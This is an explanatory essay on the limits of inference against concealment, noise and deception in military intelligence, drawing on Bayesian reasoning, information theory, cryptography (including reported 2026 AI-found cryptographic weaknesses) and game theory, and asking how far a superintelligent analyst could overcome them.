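# Whether better inference can see through concealment, noise and deception in war and intelligence

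## What an analyst has to infer, and what can stand in the way

Intelligence analysts estimate what another state or armed group can do and what it intends to do, using evidence that is incomplete and that the other side may have tampered with. One branch of this work, called warning, aims to alert a government to an attack early enough for the government to act.

In a typical warning problem, a large country has been quarrelling with a smaller neighbour for months. Satellite photographs now show three of the larger country's armoured divisions close to the border, and its foreign ministry has announced an exercise. An analyst in a third country has until morning to say whether the divisions will attack.

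A signal is any evidence of what the large country will really do. For example, if the attack is real and a river runs along the border, a photograph of army engineers bringing up bridging equipment would be a signal. Concealment, noise and deception can each keep the analyst from finding signals or interpreting them correctly, and each affects the evidence differently.

Concealment keeps evidence from reaching the other side. The divisions move at night, commanders send orders by courier instead of radio, and the engineers hide their bridges under netting. The analyst's file is thinner, though everything in it is still true. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant or suggests a different conclusion, though nobody planted it, such as a routine call-up of reservists or an embassy's report of a similar build-up last spring that came to nothing. Noise makes the file thicker, and the relevant evidence,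 or signals, may well be in it. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Wohlstetter (1962) made the contrast between signals and noise central to the study of surprise attack. Deception means supplying evidence meant to make the other side believe something false. The large country might let a forged exercise timetable reach a spy whom the analyst's service trusts. The file then contains a misleading item that looks more credible than most of the true ones.

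Collecting more intelligence is the natural way to counter concealment, but it helps much less with noise and can make it worse. Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, cautioned in *Warning Intelligence* that the sheer volume of data can impede analysis in a fast-moving crisis. Analysts may even disbelieve a threat because so many reports confirm it, since they expect an enemy planning a surprise to be less obvious. Against deception, extra reports from a channel that the opponent controls only deepen the error. *Surprise, Deception, Denial and Warning* (2013) treats surprise, deception and concealment (which American writers usually call denial) as essentially psychological, because they exploit the perceptions people use to fill the gap between what they know and what they don't.

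### Capability and intention

The analyst has to infer both the capability and the intention behind those divisions. Capability is what an opponent is physically able to do, which here depends on whether the divisions have the fuel, shells and bridges to reach the neighbour's capital. Intention is what an opponent has decided, or is inclined, to do.

Capabilities take time to build, leave physical traces and don't disappear overnight. A country needs years to equip an army and train its crews, and moving a division's ammunition takes trains and depots that a satellite can photograph. But capabilities are still hard to measure. Before its offensive in Korea in late 1950, China had probably moved at least twice as many troops into Manchuria as most estimates indicated, and supplies, which determine how far an army can go, are harder to count than soldiers.

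Intentions exist only in the minds of a few people. They can change overnight, and they may not have formed yet. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, then waited for more than three months. One regiment reportedly drew its ammunition on 9 May and had to return it. A photograph of those units in June would have shown their capabilities but very little about whether they would invade.

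Many soldiers have concluded that warning should rest on an enemy's capability alone. The argument is sound as far as it goes. Leaders can change their minds faster than the other side can mobilise, so a government that relies on judging their intentions may learn of its mistake only when it is attacked. Korea is the usual example. By November 1950 the American-led forces had taken Chinese prisoners and identified Chinese units, yet they kept advancing toward the Chinese border without preparing defences, because their commanders presumed that China did not mean to intervene in strength. The offensive that followed nearly destroyed them. A similar presumption did damage forty years later. According to a CIA paper on strategic warning, in the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it needed several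 years to recover from its war with Iran.

Under this rule, nearly every strong neighbour looks like a threat. The United States could invade Canada in any week, so a Canadian warning service that reported only on capability would have to sound the alarm every week, and people would stop reading its warnings. A government that acted on such warnings would keep its army permanently mobilised, and its neighbours, following the same rule, would have to respond. Most of these alarms would be false. Zlotnick, writing from inside the CIA, observed in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that the situation today is usually pretty much what it will be a week from today.

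Analysts look for sudden, expensive changes in capability and treat them as evidence of intention. Governments seldom pay to move three armoured divisions, with their fuel and field hospitals, unless they expect to use them. But they may intend only to threaten a neighbour, and an army deployed for that purpose looks much like one preparing to invade.

### Secrets and mysteries

Some questions about intention are secrets, which someone knows and hides, and others are mysteries, which nobody can answer because the matter isn't settled yet. Suppose the large country's president signed the attack order on Tuesday. The order is a secret, and an analyst could learn of it from a tapped telephone or a talkative aide. If the president means to decide on Friday, after seeing how the neighbour answers an ultimatum, there is no order yet to discover. A Fox News column illustrates the difference with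 Shakespeare's Richard III, who had a plan for taking the crown and shared it with his henchman, and Macbeth, who did not himself know whether he could commit murder.

Official usage draws the line between secrets and mysteries slightly differently. *The Need to Maintain an Intelligence Capability*, a chapter in the 1996 report of a US commission on the intelligence agencies, defines secrets as information that is "knowable but hidden" and mysteries as things that cannot be known. It counts as mysteries both what a foreign leader is thinking and whether that leader will still be in power in a year. The second example is sound, but the first seems to combine two cases. A leader's thinking is a mystery only while the leader is undecided. A leader who has made a decision has usually told somebody, and a foreign intelligence service can learn what that person knows.

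In *Risks and Riddles*, published in Smithsonian magazine, Treverton uses the word "puzzles" for what others call secrets. Treverton, who had helped to run the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's joint estimates, gives the number, range and accuracy of Soviet missiles as standard puzzles. The answers existed, and the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites to find them. A mystery depends on how a large number of factors will interact in the future, so an analyst can only frame it, by working out which factors matter and how they have combined before. Treverton also suggests that puzzles are hard to solve when there is too little information, while mysteries often arise from too much. That is true of many cases, but whether an answer exists is a separate question from how much noise surrounds it. For example, a plot known to a dozen people is a secret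 even when the clues to it are buried among irrelevant reports.

Evidence still helps with mysteries. A British Academy paper on the approach to the Iraq war lists as common ground the idea that acquiring an opponent's secrets makes the remaining mysteries less opaque. An analyst who learns that the president has told the army to be ready by Friday still doesn't know what the president will choose, but can rule out an attack on Wednesday. Although a good enough source can make an analyst nearly certain about a secret, even a flawless analyst can only give a probability for a mystery, and the president could not give a certain answer either.

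### How much a piece of evidence should count

Probabilities need a rule for changing them when new evidence comes in, and the standard one is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance of attack is the same as odds of 1 to 9: one chance of attack for every nine of no attack. The rule is

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence. They should start from the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

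Suppose the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 9 on an attack, and a new photograph shows field hospitals going up behind the three divisions. She judges that a country about to attack would set up hospitals like these 60% of the time, and a country holding an exercise 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Multiplying the starting odds by 6 gives 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of attack. The photograph has quadrupled the probability of attack, but an attack is still less likely than not. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 6 would bring the odds to 36 to 9, or 80%, provided it was independent of the first. Ambulances beside the hospitals would add almost nothing if the same order sent both.

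Now suppose a report arrives that the divisions have been practising river crossings, which they would be just as likely to do before an attack as during an exercise. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds remain 6 to 9. A hundred such reports would not change the odds, however dramatic the reports or clever the analyst.

Zlotnick, who took part in CIA trials in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratios and a machine did the multiplying, shows how the troop movement can have a ratio near 1. "No invasion" covers at least two possibilities. The large country may leave its neighbour alone, or it may apply every pressure short of war. By the time the divisions move, months of threats and military alerts have already made the first possibility very hard to believe. That leaves pressure as the only alternative to invasion, and a country applying pressure would also be expected to send troops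 to the border. So the movement barely shifts the odds, even though everyone remembers it as the obvious clue once the invasion has happened.

Under the rule, concealment removes items that would have had high ratios. Radio silence can still be evidence of an attack if armies go quiet before attacking but talk freely on exercise. A country that keeps strict radio discipline all year removes that clue too. Deception makes the analyst use the wrong ratio. An analyst who believes the forged timetable is genuine judges it four times as likely to turn up if no attack is coming, so the odds of an attack fall from 6 to 9 down to 6 to 36, a probability of about 14%. But if a country planning an attack would be sure to plant such a timetable, and real timetables seldom leak, its appearance is a reason to raise the estimate.

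Two of the difficulties Zlotnick describes directly affect judgments about intentions. One is that evidence about intentions becomes less reliable as it ages. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them had to allow that governments reconsider, so the assurances became weaker evidence each week. The other difficulty is that evaluating a report can be circular, because how far an analyst trusts it depends on how plausible its content seems, which depends on what the analyst already thinks. Analysts who found it incredible that Moscow would ship missiles to Cuba had reason, given that belief, to doubt refugees who claimed to have seen something like missiles near Havana.

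### The better analyst

"The better analyst" here means a reasoner, human or machine, who draws far more from the same evidence than other analysts do. The better analyst would estimate likelihood ratios more accurately, notice when two reports come from one source, and think of explanations that others had missed. A better memory would also help. Grabo held that the most accurate warnings tend to come from a continuing review of material received over weeks or months, which analysts who must keep up with the day's traffic have no time for. But the better analyst cannot learn anything from an item whose true likelihood ratio is 1, or from a conversation that nobody recorded.

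The benefits of more evidence should be counted separately from those of better inference, even though good inference often leads to more evidence. Grabo notes that where collection seemed to be at fault, the root cause was sometimes a poor assessment of the threat, which left the available means of collection pointing elsewhere. Having a decision maker who listens is another separate benefit. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites work by Borer, Twining and Burkett on the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By their account, US intelligence produced clear warnings in all three cases, but presidents and defence leaders did not widely recognise them because they were pursuing other policies. Better analysis would therefore have done little to help those leaders.

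Some people who study surprise expect that analysts could have foreseen most surprises from the information they had. Grabo leans this way, writing that studies have often found inadequate analysis, more than poor collection, to be the main cause of failure. Hindsight can bias such studies, because the people writing them know which reports turned out to matter. Others expect that analysts could not have resolved much of the uncertainty from the information they had. The political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, and the 1996 commission thought that relevant information would be missing however many means of collection the United States deployed.

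Cuba in 1962 shows how hard it can be to choose between these two expectations. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) notes that American U-2 spy planes did not fly over the island for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that there were no offensive missiles there, because the Soviet Union had never done anything like that before. No reasoning could have supplied the photographs, but there were also reports from refugees. Whether those deserved more weight depends on how often similar reports had been wrong, which a careful analyst could have tried to estimate. If the first expectation is right, files reopened without hindsight should contain many items with ratios well above 1, and strong reasoners should beat ordinary ones by a wide margin on the same material. If the second is right, even the best reasoners should soon reach a limit.

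The dispute now extends to how well a superintelligent AI, one far better than any person at nearly all intellectual work, could predict its opponents' moves. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, expects that even such an AI would be surprised, because data will be missing or false, opponents will react to each other, and the future is not yet determined. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that opponents learn to avoid being predictable. AI may also change how much evidence is available, and RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* lists hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions.

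On the other side, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online supplement to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people badly underrate what such a mind would see. It offers a useful standard called epistemic efficiency. One reasoner is efficient relative to another, within a domain, if the second cannot predict any of the ways in which the first is mistaken. This standard is demanding but falls well short of omniscience. In the supplement's example, very advanced alien visitors could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human could tell whether their estimate was too high or too low. Similarly, an AI could be efficient relative to every human analyst and still be unsure whether an attack across the border was coming, putting the chance at, say, 40%.

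## Mathematical limits on recovering hidden information

For some problems, mathematicians can prove how well the best possible analyst would do. The proofs come from information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. The theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and each doubling of the number of equally likely possibilities adds another.

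Suppose a country knows that an invader will land on one of eight beaches, and has no reason to think any of them likelier than the rest. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so its analyst starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A report then arrives from an agent in the invader's main port. The mutual information between the report and the true beach is the average amount by which reading the report reduces the uncertainty:

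mutual information = uncertainty before the report − average uncertainty after it.

If the agent reliably reports whether the fleet will turn north or south, and four beaches lie in each direction, the report carries 1 bit of information and leaves the analyst with four possible beaches, or 2 bits of uncertainty. If the agent would have sent the same report whichever beach the invader had chosen, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the report carries no information about the beach.

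### What better processing can and cannot do

According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, no processing of a report can add information about the fact behind it. Write X for the true beach, Y for the report and Z for whatever the analyst makes of the report. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

where I stands for mutual information. Translating the report, summarising it or feeding it to a computer model can lose information or preserve it, but can't create any. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a tank may help a tired human to see what is there. If it also draws in a gun barrel that the camera didn't capture, the barrel comes from what tanks usually look like, which is prior knowledge and not evidence about this tank.

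The inequality leaves room for a better analyst because it applies to the whole file, not to each item separately. Suppose an intercepted message gives the landing place as "Walnut", and a captured sheet lists the code name of every beach without indicating which one the invader chose. Together the documents carry all 3 bits of information about the beach, though neither carries any alone. An analyst who connects them stays within the inequality, since the information was already in the file. The theorem doesn't establish how much of a typical file human analysts leave unused.

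Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, turns missing information into a minimum rate of error. Let P be the probability that the analyst names the wrong beach, and h(P) the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the answer is wrong. Then

remaining uncertainty ≤ h(P) + P × log₂(7).

Someone who knew the truth could resolve the analyst's uncertainty in two steps, by saying whether the answer was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other seven beaches was correct. The first step supplies h(P) bits on average. The second supplies at most log₂(7), or about 2.81 bits, and is needed only when the answer is wrong, which happens a fraction P of the time. Together, the two steps must supply enough information on average to remove the uncertainty left by the evidence.

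Evidence carrying 1 bit leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. The smallest P that satisfies the inequality is then about 0.37, where h(P) is roughly 0.95 and the other term is roughly 1.05. So any analyst, however intelligent, will be wrong at least about 37% of the time over many problems like this one. Being right 90% of the time would require evidence carrying at least 2.25 of the 3 bits.

An analyst can reach this bound only with a particular kind of evidence, such as an agent who names the right beach 63% of the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random. The agent who distinguished north from south also supplied 1 bit, but that report left four possible beaches, so even a perfect reasoner would choose the wrong one 75% of the time.

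### Ciphers that no analyst can break

Shannon applied the same ideas to ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A sender turns a message into a ciphertext using a key that only the sender and receiver know. Shannon assumed an enemy who intercepts the ciphertext and has unlimited time and computing power. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability that even this enemy should assign to any possible message. The mutual information between message and ciphertext is then zero.

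The one-time pad achieves this. In an example with eight beaches numbered 0 to 7, the invader's headquarters and fleet share a secret list of random numbers in the same range. To send the name of a beach, headquarters adds the next number on the list, called the key, and subtracts 8 if the total is 8 or more. For beach 5 and key 6 the total is 11, so it transmits 3. An interceptor who sees the 3 knows that it could mean beach 5 with key 6, beach 2 with key 1, beach 3 with key 0, and so on. Exactly one key fits each beach, and all the keys were equally likely, so the beaches remain equally likely too. A superintelligent AI with only this ciphertext would name the right beach one time in eight.

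Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much uncertainty as the message. If headquarters encrypted its choice of beach with one of only four possible keys, an interceptor could try all four on the ciphertext and would get at most four beaches, which rules out any others. A government that wants perfect secrecy must therefore deliver, in advance and by a safe route, at least as much random key as it will ever send in messages.

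The sender also has to use each piece of key only once. If headquarters encrypts two landing orders with the same key number, an interceptor can subtract one ciphertext from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two beach numbers, which reduces the uncertainty about the pair from 6 bits to 3. Soviet reuse of pad pages enabled American codebreakers to decrypt some of the messages known as Venona.

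Most ciphers use a short key for a lot of text, so the ciphertext gradually gives the message away. The unicity distance is roughly how much of it an interceptor needs before only one sensible message fits:

unicity distance = key entropy ÷ redundancy per letter.

Key entropy is the uncertainty about the key, in bits. Redundancy is the difference between the most information a letter could carry and the amount it carries on average. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits. In real English, letters are partly predictable from those before them, as when a U almost always follows a Q, so each carries only around 1.5 bits. The redundancy is therefore about 3.2 bits per letter.

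A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, so the key entropy is 88.4 bits. Dividing by the redundancy of English, about 3.2 bits per letter, gives an estimate of 28 letters for the length of ciphertext needed to determine the message. A four-letter intercept could mean LAND, WAIT or any other word with four different letters, and nobody could tell which from the ciphertext alone. When the intercept is much longer than 28 letters, usually only one reading makes sense.

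### Ciphers that only effort protects

For English text and a modern cipher with a 128-bit key, the unicity distance is about 40 letters, or one short sentence. Anyone who records an encrypted email of ordinary length therefore has enough information, in principle, to determine its contents. The computation required stops them, because a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need around ten trillion years to try them all.

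A correctly used one-time pad has perfect secrecy, so a more intelligent analyst has no advantage in breaking it. Ciphers that rely on the effort needed to break them have only computational secrecy, and a better mathematician may find a short cut, as codebreakers did with the German cipher machines Enigma and Tunny. Cryptographers trust such ciphers mainly because many capable people have tried and failed to break them, but a more capable attacker may succeed.

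AI models found several shortcuts in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). Estimates for the two larger versions fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², but both remain impractical to attack. The AI model developed and verified the attack in roughly 60 hours. No system in use relied on HAWK.

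Anthropic's results of 30 November 2026 concerned more important ciphers, those based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, which could break much of today's older encryption if engineers managed to build large ones. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore based several of its "post-quantum" standards on these problems. They include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which is for signatures. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency, and that the best practical attacks essentially ignore the structure. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

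In theory, the new algorithm is a very large improvement. Cryptographers had expected an attacker's work to grow roughly exponentially with n, the size of the structured part of the lattice, so doubling n would square the work. With the new algorithm, the work grows more like n raised to the power log n. If that were the whole formula, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the work from 2¹⁰⁰ steps to 2¹²¹, rather than 2²⁰⁰.

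The attack has so far brought no practical improvement, because the formula leaves out enormous constants. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, studied the results before publication. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though they are also far out of reach. In addition, the speed-up applies only as n grows, while the standards keep n fixed at 256 and increase security by adding components.

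Experts disagree more about what will happen next than about the present danger. The quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody can still consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers, and noted that people very often improve such constants. NIST (2026) assessed the results in December and remained confident in its standards. CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether they will make the standards easier to break. CIRG's position seems the most reasonable of the three, because there is little experience to show how far a model this strong could push the attack.

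Greater mathematical ability can also help a cipher's defenders, because a strong mathematician's failure to find a short cut is some evidence that none exists. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice systems. The company also found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cipher, and no better quantum attack on those without the extra structure.

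Other discoveries may have moved the limit further. On 2 December the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies haven't named the algorithms, so outsiders can't calculate how much easier the attacks have become. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

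Governments can also store encrypted messages that they cannot yet read. If someone finds a shortcut for breaking the encryption in ten years, governments will be able to read the messages they stored this year, some of which will still be useful. Messages encrypted with a correctly used one-time pad will still be unreadable.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Even perfect secrecy covers only the content of a message. An interceptor can usually see who sent it, to whom, when, and roughly how long it was. If headquarters suddenly sends hundreds of encrypted messages to the four northern ports and none to the southern ones, the analyst may be able to narrow eight possible landing beaches to four without decrypting any of them.

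An army can hide these traffic patterns by sending the same amount of meaningless traffic to every port every day, so that real orders cause no visible change. It has to start long before it plans anything and keep devoting resources to it. The patterns are separate from the ciphertext's content, so Shannon's theorem doesn't limit what an analyst can learn from them.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, gives an example from the secrecy over the AI companies' discoveries. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the undisclosed finding might be an attack, using ordinary computers, on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Much of the web relies on this family of ciphers. The inference could be wrong, but officials who want people to stop using a weak cipher have to treat it differently from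 the others, and anyone can see the difference.

### When there is nothing yet to find

Some uncertainty would remain even if nobody hid anything. An invader who needs a calm sea doesn't know a month ahead which day will be calm enough, so a spy in the invader's headquarters couldn't find out either.

Weather is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what any intellect could predict. They note that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than guessing from the location's historical climate. More precise measurements extend forecasts only logarithmically. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its errors have grown about a thousandfold. If errors double every day, that takes ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise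 would add ten more days, and instruments a million times more precise would add twenty. Quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms prevents measurements from improving indefinitely.

A superintelligence might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often May storms close the beaches, better than people do. For some systems even the statistics change unpredictably, so no forecaster could rely on them for long.

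Heninger and Johnson extend the argument to people. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others, and whether the whole brain amplifies tiny uncertainties into different behaviour is still an open question. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. That is plausible for a close decision made under pressure. But some behaviour is predictable even if neurons are chaotic. Most presidents attend their own cabinet meetings, and a war plan that thousands of people are carrying out is much less sensitive to one person's mood.

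Mysteries, such as a decision that hasn't been made yet, limit prediction even without chaos. But an analyst who can't predict whether a neighbour will reject a president's ultimatum may still be able to confidently predict what the president would do if it were rejected. That forecast may be more useful. Leaders can also deliberately make themselves unpredictable by choosing at random.

Commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the online forum LessWrong objected that intelligence is for acting as well as predicting. People cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes. Similarly, a defender who can't tell which beach the invader will choose can keep reserves inland, within reach of all eight. Another commenter argued that someone who can repeatedly measure and nudge a chaotic system can often steer it. That works less well on an opponent, who is also watching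 and can correct for the nudges.

The most important objection is that a limit may be far above present human performance. Sotala had already made this point against earlier arguments from unpredictability in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Sotala accepts that the limits are real and that predicting further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements, but argues that this does not mean humans are close to the limits. Heninger and Johnson agree that many tasks leave ample room above human ability, so the disagreement is over which tasks those are.

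Sotala cites suggestive evidence about intelligence work from the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions whose experts perform well or badly. His list puts weather forecasters and photo interpreters among the good performers and intelligence analysts among the bad. Shanteau attributes the difference partly to feedback, since weather forecasters face the same task every day and quickly learn whether they were right. If intelligence analysts perform badly because they get poor feedback, a reasoner with better training could do much better from the same files. But such a reasoner could not do much better if the analysts perform badly because their questions are mostly about things that nobody has decided yet.

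## Opponents who randomize and opponents who mislead: results from game theory

When an opponent leaves a choice to chance, an analyst can predict only the odds of each option. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on others' choices, shows how well the best possible analyst would do against such an opponent.

Suppose an attacker can raid one of two sites, A and B, and a defender can guard only one. The attacker gains 3 from raiding an unguarded A, 1 from raiding an unguarded B, and nothing from raiding a guarded site. The game is zero-sum, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

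| Attacker's gain | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker strikes B | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who always strikes A, the richer site, gains nothing once the defender notices the habit, and the same is true of always striking B. The attacker does better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. The attacker could, for example, toss two coins before each raid and strike A only if both land heads, which happens one time in four. If the defender guards A, the attacker gains 1 from the three quarters of raids that go to B, an average of 0.75. If the defender guards B, the attacker gains 3 from the quarter that go to A, which is also 0.75. A defender who knows about the coins and reasons perfectly still can't push the average lower.

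The defender can do something similar by guarding A three times in four. A raid on A then gains 3 a quarter of the time and a raid on B gains 1 three quarters of the time, so no attacker can average more than 0.75, however clever. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a value like this, a result known as the minimax theorem. One player can guarantee averaging at least that value, and the other can prevent them from averaging more. A pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone is a Nash equilibrium.

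Accurate forecasts don't necessarily help the defender here. An analyst who predicted B before every raid would be right 75% of the time, but a defender who acted on the forecasts by always guarding B would still lose 0.75 on average, because the raids on A do three times the damage. Once the attacker noticed and raided only A, the loss would rise to 3.

Analysis is still useful for working out what the game is. A defender who wrongly thought the two sites equally valuable would guard each half the time, and an attacker who always struck A would then average 1.5, twice the value of the game. If there were a third site worth 0.5, an analyst could tell the defender to leave it unguarded, since the attacker can average 0.75 by attacking the other two.

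### Deception between rational players

Hespanha shows in *Application and Value of Deception* that deception can arise even between players who reason perfectly. In his example, an attacker launches an air strike on one of two targets, and the defender has three units to divide between them. The attacker's loss is 0 if no units protect the target it strikes, c₁ if one does, c₂ if two do and 1 if all three do. c₁ and c₂ lie between 0 and 1, and c₂ is at least as large as c₁.

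Take c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.8. If neither side knows anything about the other's choice, the attacker should pick a target by tossing a coin. The defender should put two units at one target and one at the other, also choosing at random which target gets two. The attacker's average loss is then halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. (If c₁ and c₂ added up to less than 1, the defender would do better to put all three units at one target.)

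Hespanha then allows the defender to reveal one unit while hiding the others. A "blind" attacker ignores what it sees. A "naive" attacker avoids the target where it sees a unit, and a "counter-deception" attacker strikes that target because it assumes the defender is showing a unit at the less defended one. If the defender knows the attacker is naive, it shows the lone unit at the less defended target, and the attacker meets the two hidden units at the other target every time, losing 0.8. If it knows the attacker is the counter-deception type, it shows a unit at the better defended target, with the same result.

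In one equilibrium, the attacker ignores what it sees. In another, the defender shows a unit at the weaker target half the time and at the stronger target the other half, while the attacker mixes naive and counter-deception responses equally. The average loss is 0.65 in both. The sighting is equally probable whichever target is weaker, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The planted information therefore doesn't help the attacker, even though the unit it sees is real. It doesn't help the defender either, because a rational attacker isn't fooled by it.

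Planting information does help a defender whose opponent has other evidence. Suppose the attacker's sensors detect a hidden pair of units 60% of the time and a hidden single unit 10% of the time. If the defender hides everything, the attacker can cut its average loss from 0.65 to 0.575 by avoiding detected units. If the defender leaves the single unit uncamouflaged, and the sensors detect it 40% of the time, the attacker should still avoid detected units, but its average loss rises to 0.62. Hespanha calls such sensors trustworthy because they are at least as likely to detect the hidden pair as the uncamouflaged single unit.

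If the sensors would instead detect the uncamouflaged unit 70% of the time, they are no longer trustworthy, and the defender's best policy is to display the lone unit five times in six and hide it otherwise. The sensors then detect it 60% of the time on average, as often as they detect the hidden pair. A detection therefore carries no information about which target is weaker, and the attacker's loss rises back to 0.65. The attacker cannot use its sensors even if it knows the whole policy and believes nothing false.

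Deception constrains the defender, who must split its units to have a weaker target to advertise. When c₁ and c₂ add up to less than 1, splitting the units gives poor protection, so the defender sometimes puts all three at one target instead. The attacker then gets some useful information even from untrustworthy sensors, and its average loss falls below the 0.5 it would suffer without them.

Hespanha also argues that limited computation can leave a player open to deception even when nothing is hidden. Human players used to beat early chess programs, which looked only a few moves ahead, by steering them into positions that seemed good over those moves but turned out badly later. A player can also create diversions so that an opponent with limited attention studies the wrong part of the board. The Allied diversions before the Normandy landings of 1944 exploited both limited attention and limited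 information. A better analyst would be much harder to fool with diversions, but would do no better than anyone else with the untrustworthy sensors in the example.

### When to use up a means of surprise

A double agent who tells one decisive lie may never be believed again. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treats this as a general problem that applies to broken codes and new weapons. Using such an asset risks losing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

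Axelrod illustrates the problem with a dice game. The expected winnings he lists fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop after any roll, collecting $3 for each spot showing. Always stopping after one roll has expected winnings of $7. Holding out for a six has an expected loss of $3, because it takes six rolls on average to get one. The best rule is to stop at three or higher, which has expected winnings of $8.25.

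A later version by Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), gives a formula for the value of an asset that its owner uses only when the stakes reach some threshold:

value = p × G ÷ [(1 − wP) + p × w × (P − S)].

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G is the average gain when they do. P, or persistence, is the chance that the asset survives to the next period if the owner doesn't use it, and S, or stealth, is the chance that it survives being used. The discount factor w makes later gains count for less.

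If a double agent has P = 0.9, S = 0.1 and w = 0.9, and the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the controller should have the agent lie when the stakes are 4 or higher. If the stakes are instead equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the threshold rises to 16, so the agent should tell the truth two thirds of the time. International affairs are probably more like the second case, since the most important events matter far more than typical ones.

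A source's long record of honesty is therefore weak evidence that it will be honest when it matters most. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a source is a double agent, then checks 20 of its reports on minor matters and finds them all true. If a genuine source would almost always be right about such things, and so would a double agent whose controller was saving the lie for later, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 10%. The record rules out only a controller who would have lied sooner. A perfect record could even be grounds for suspicion. If a genuine source would be right only 90% of the time, it would have about a 12% chance of getting 20 independent reports right, whereas a double agent passing on checked facts would almost certainly do so. The probability of a double agent then rises to nearly 50%, unless a careful controller would have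 included a few mistakes.

Axelrod concludes that leaders may be overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become large. But when the sociologist Erving Goffman suggested that perhaps nothing should be trusted once the stakes are high enough, Axelrod replied that something has to be. In the first version of the example, an analyst who discarded the source on the critical day would be rejecting a genuine one nine times out of ten.

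Axelrod also suggests that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise. For example, if satellites photograph an army's exercise every autumn, the army can establish a routine and later use it as cover for an attack. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find similar patience in a model of a spy who has secret intelligence about a target. The spy at first avoids acting on the intelligence to seem ignorant, so the target becomes less careful. Eventually the temptation to exploit the intelligence is strong enough that the spy acts on it and reveals having it.

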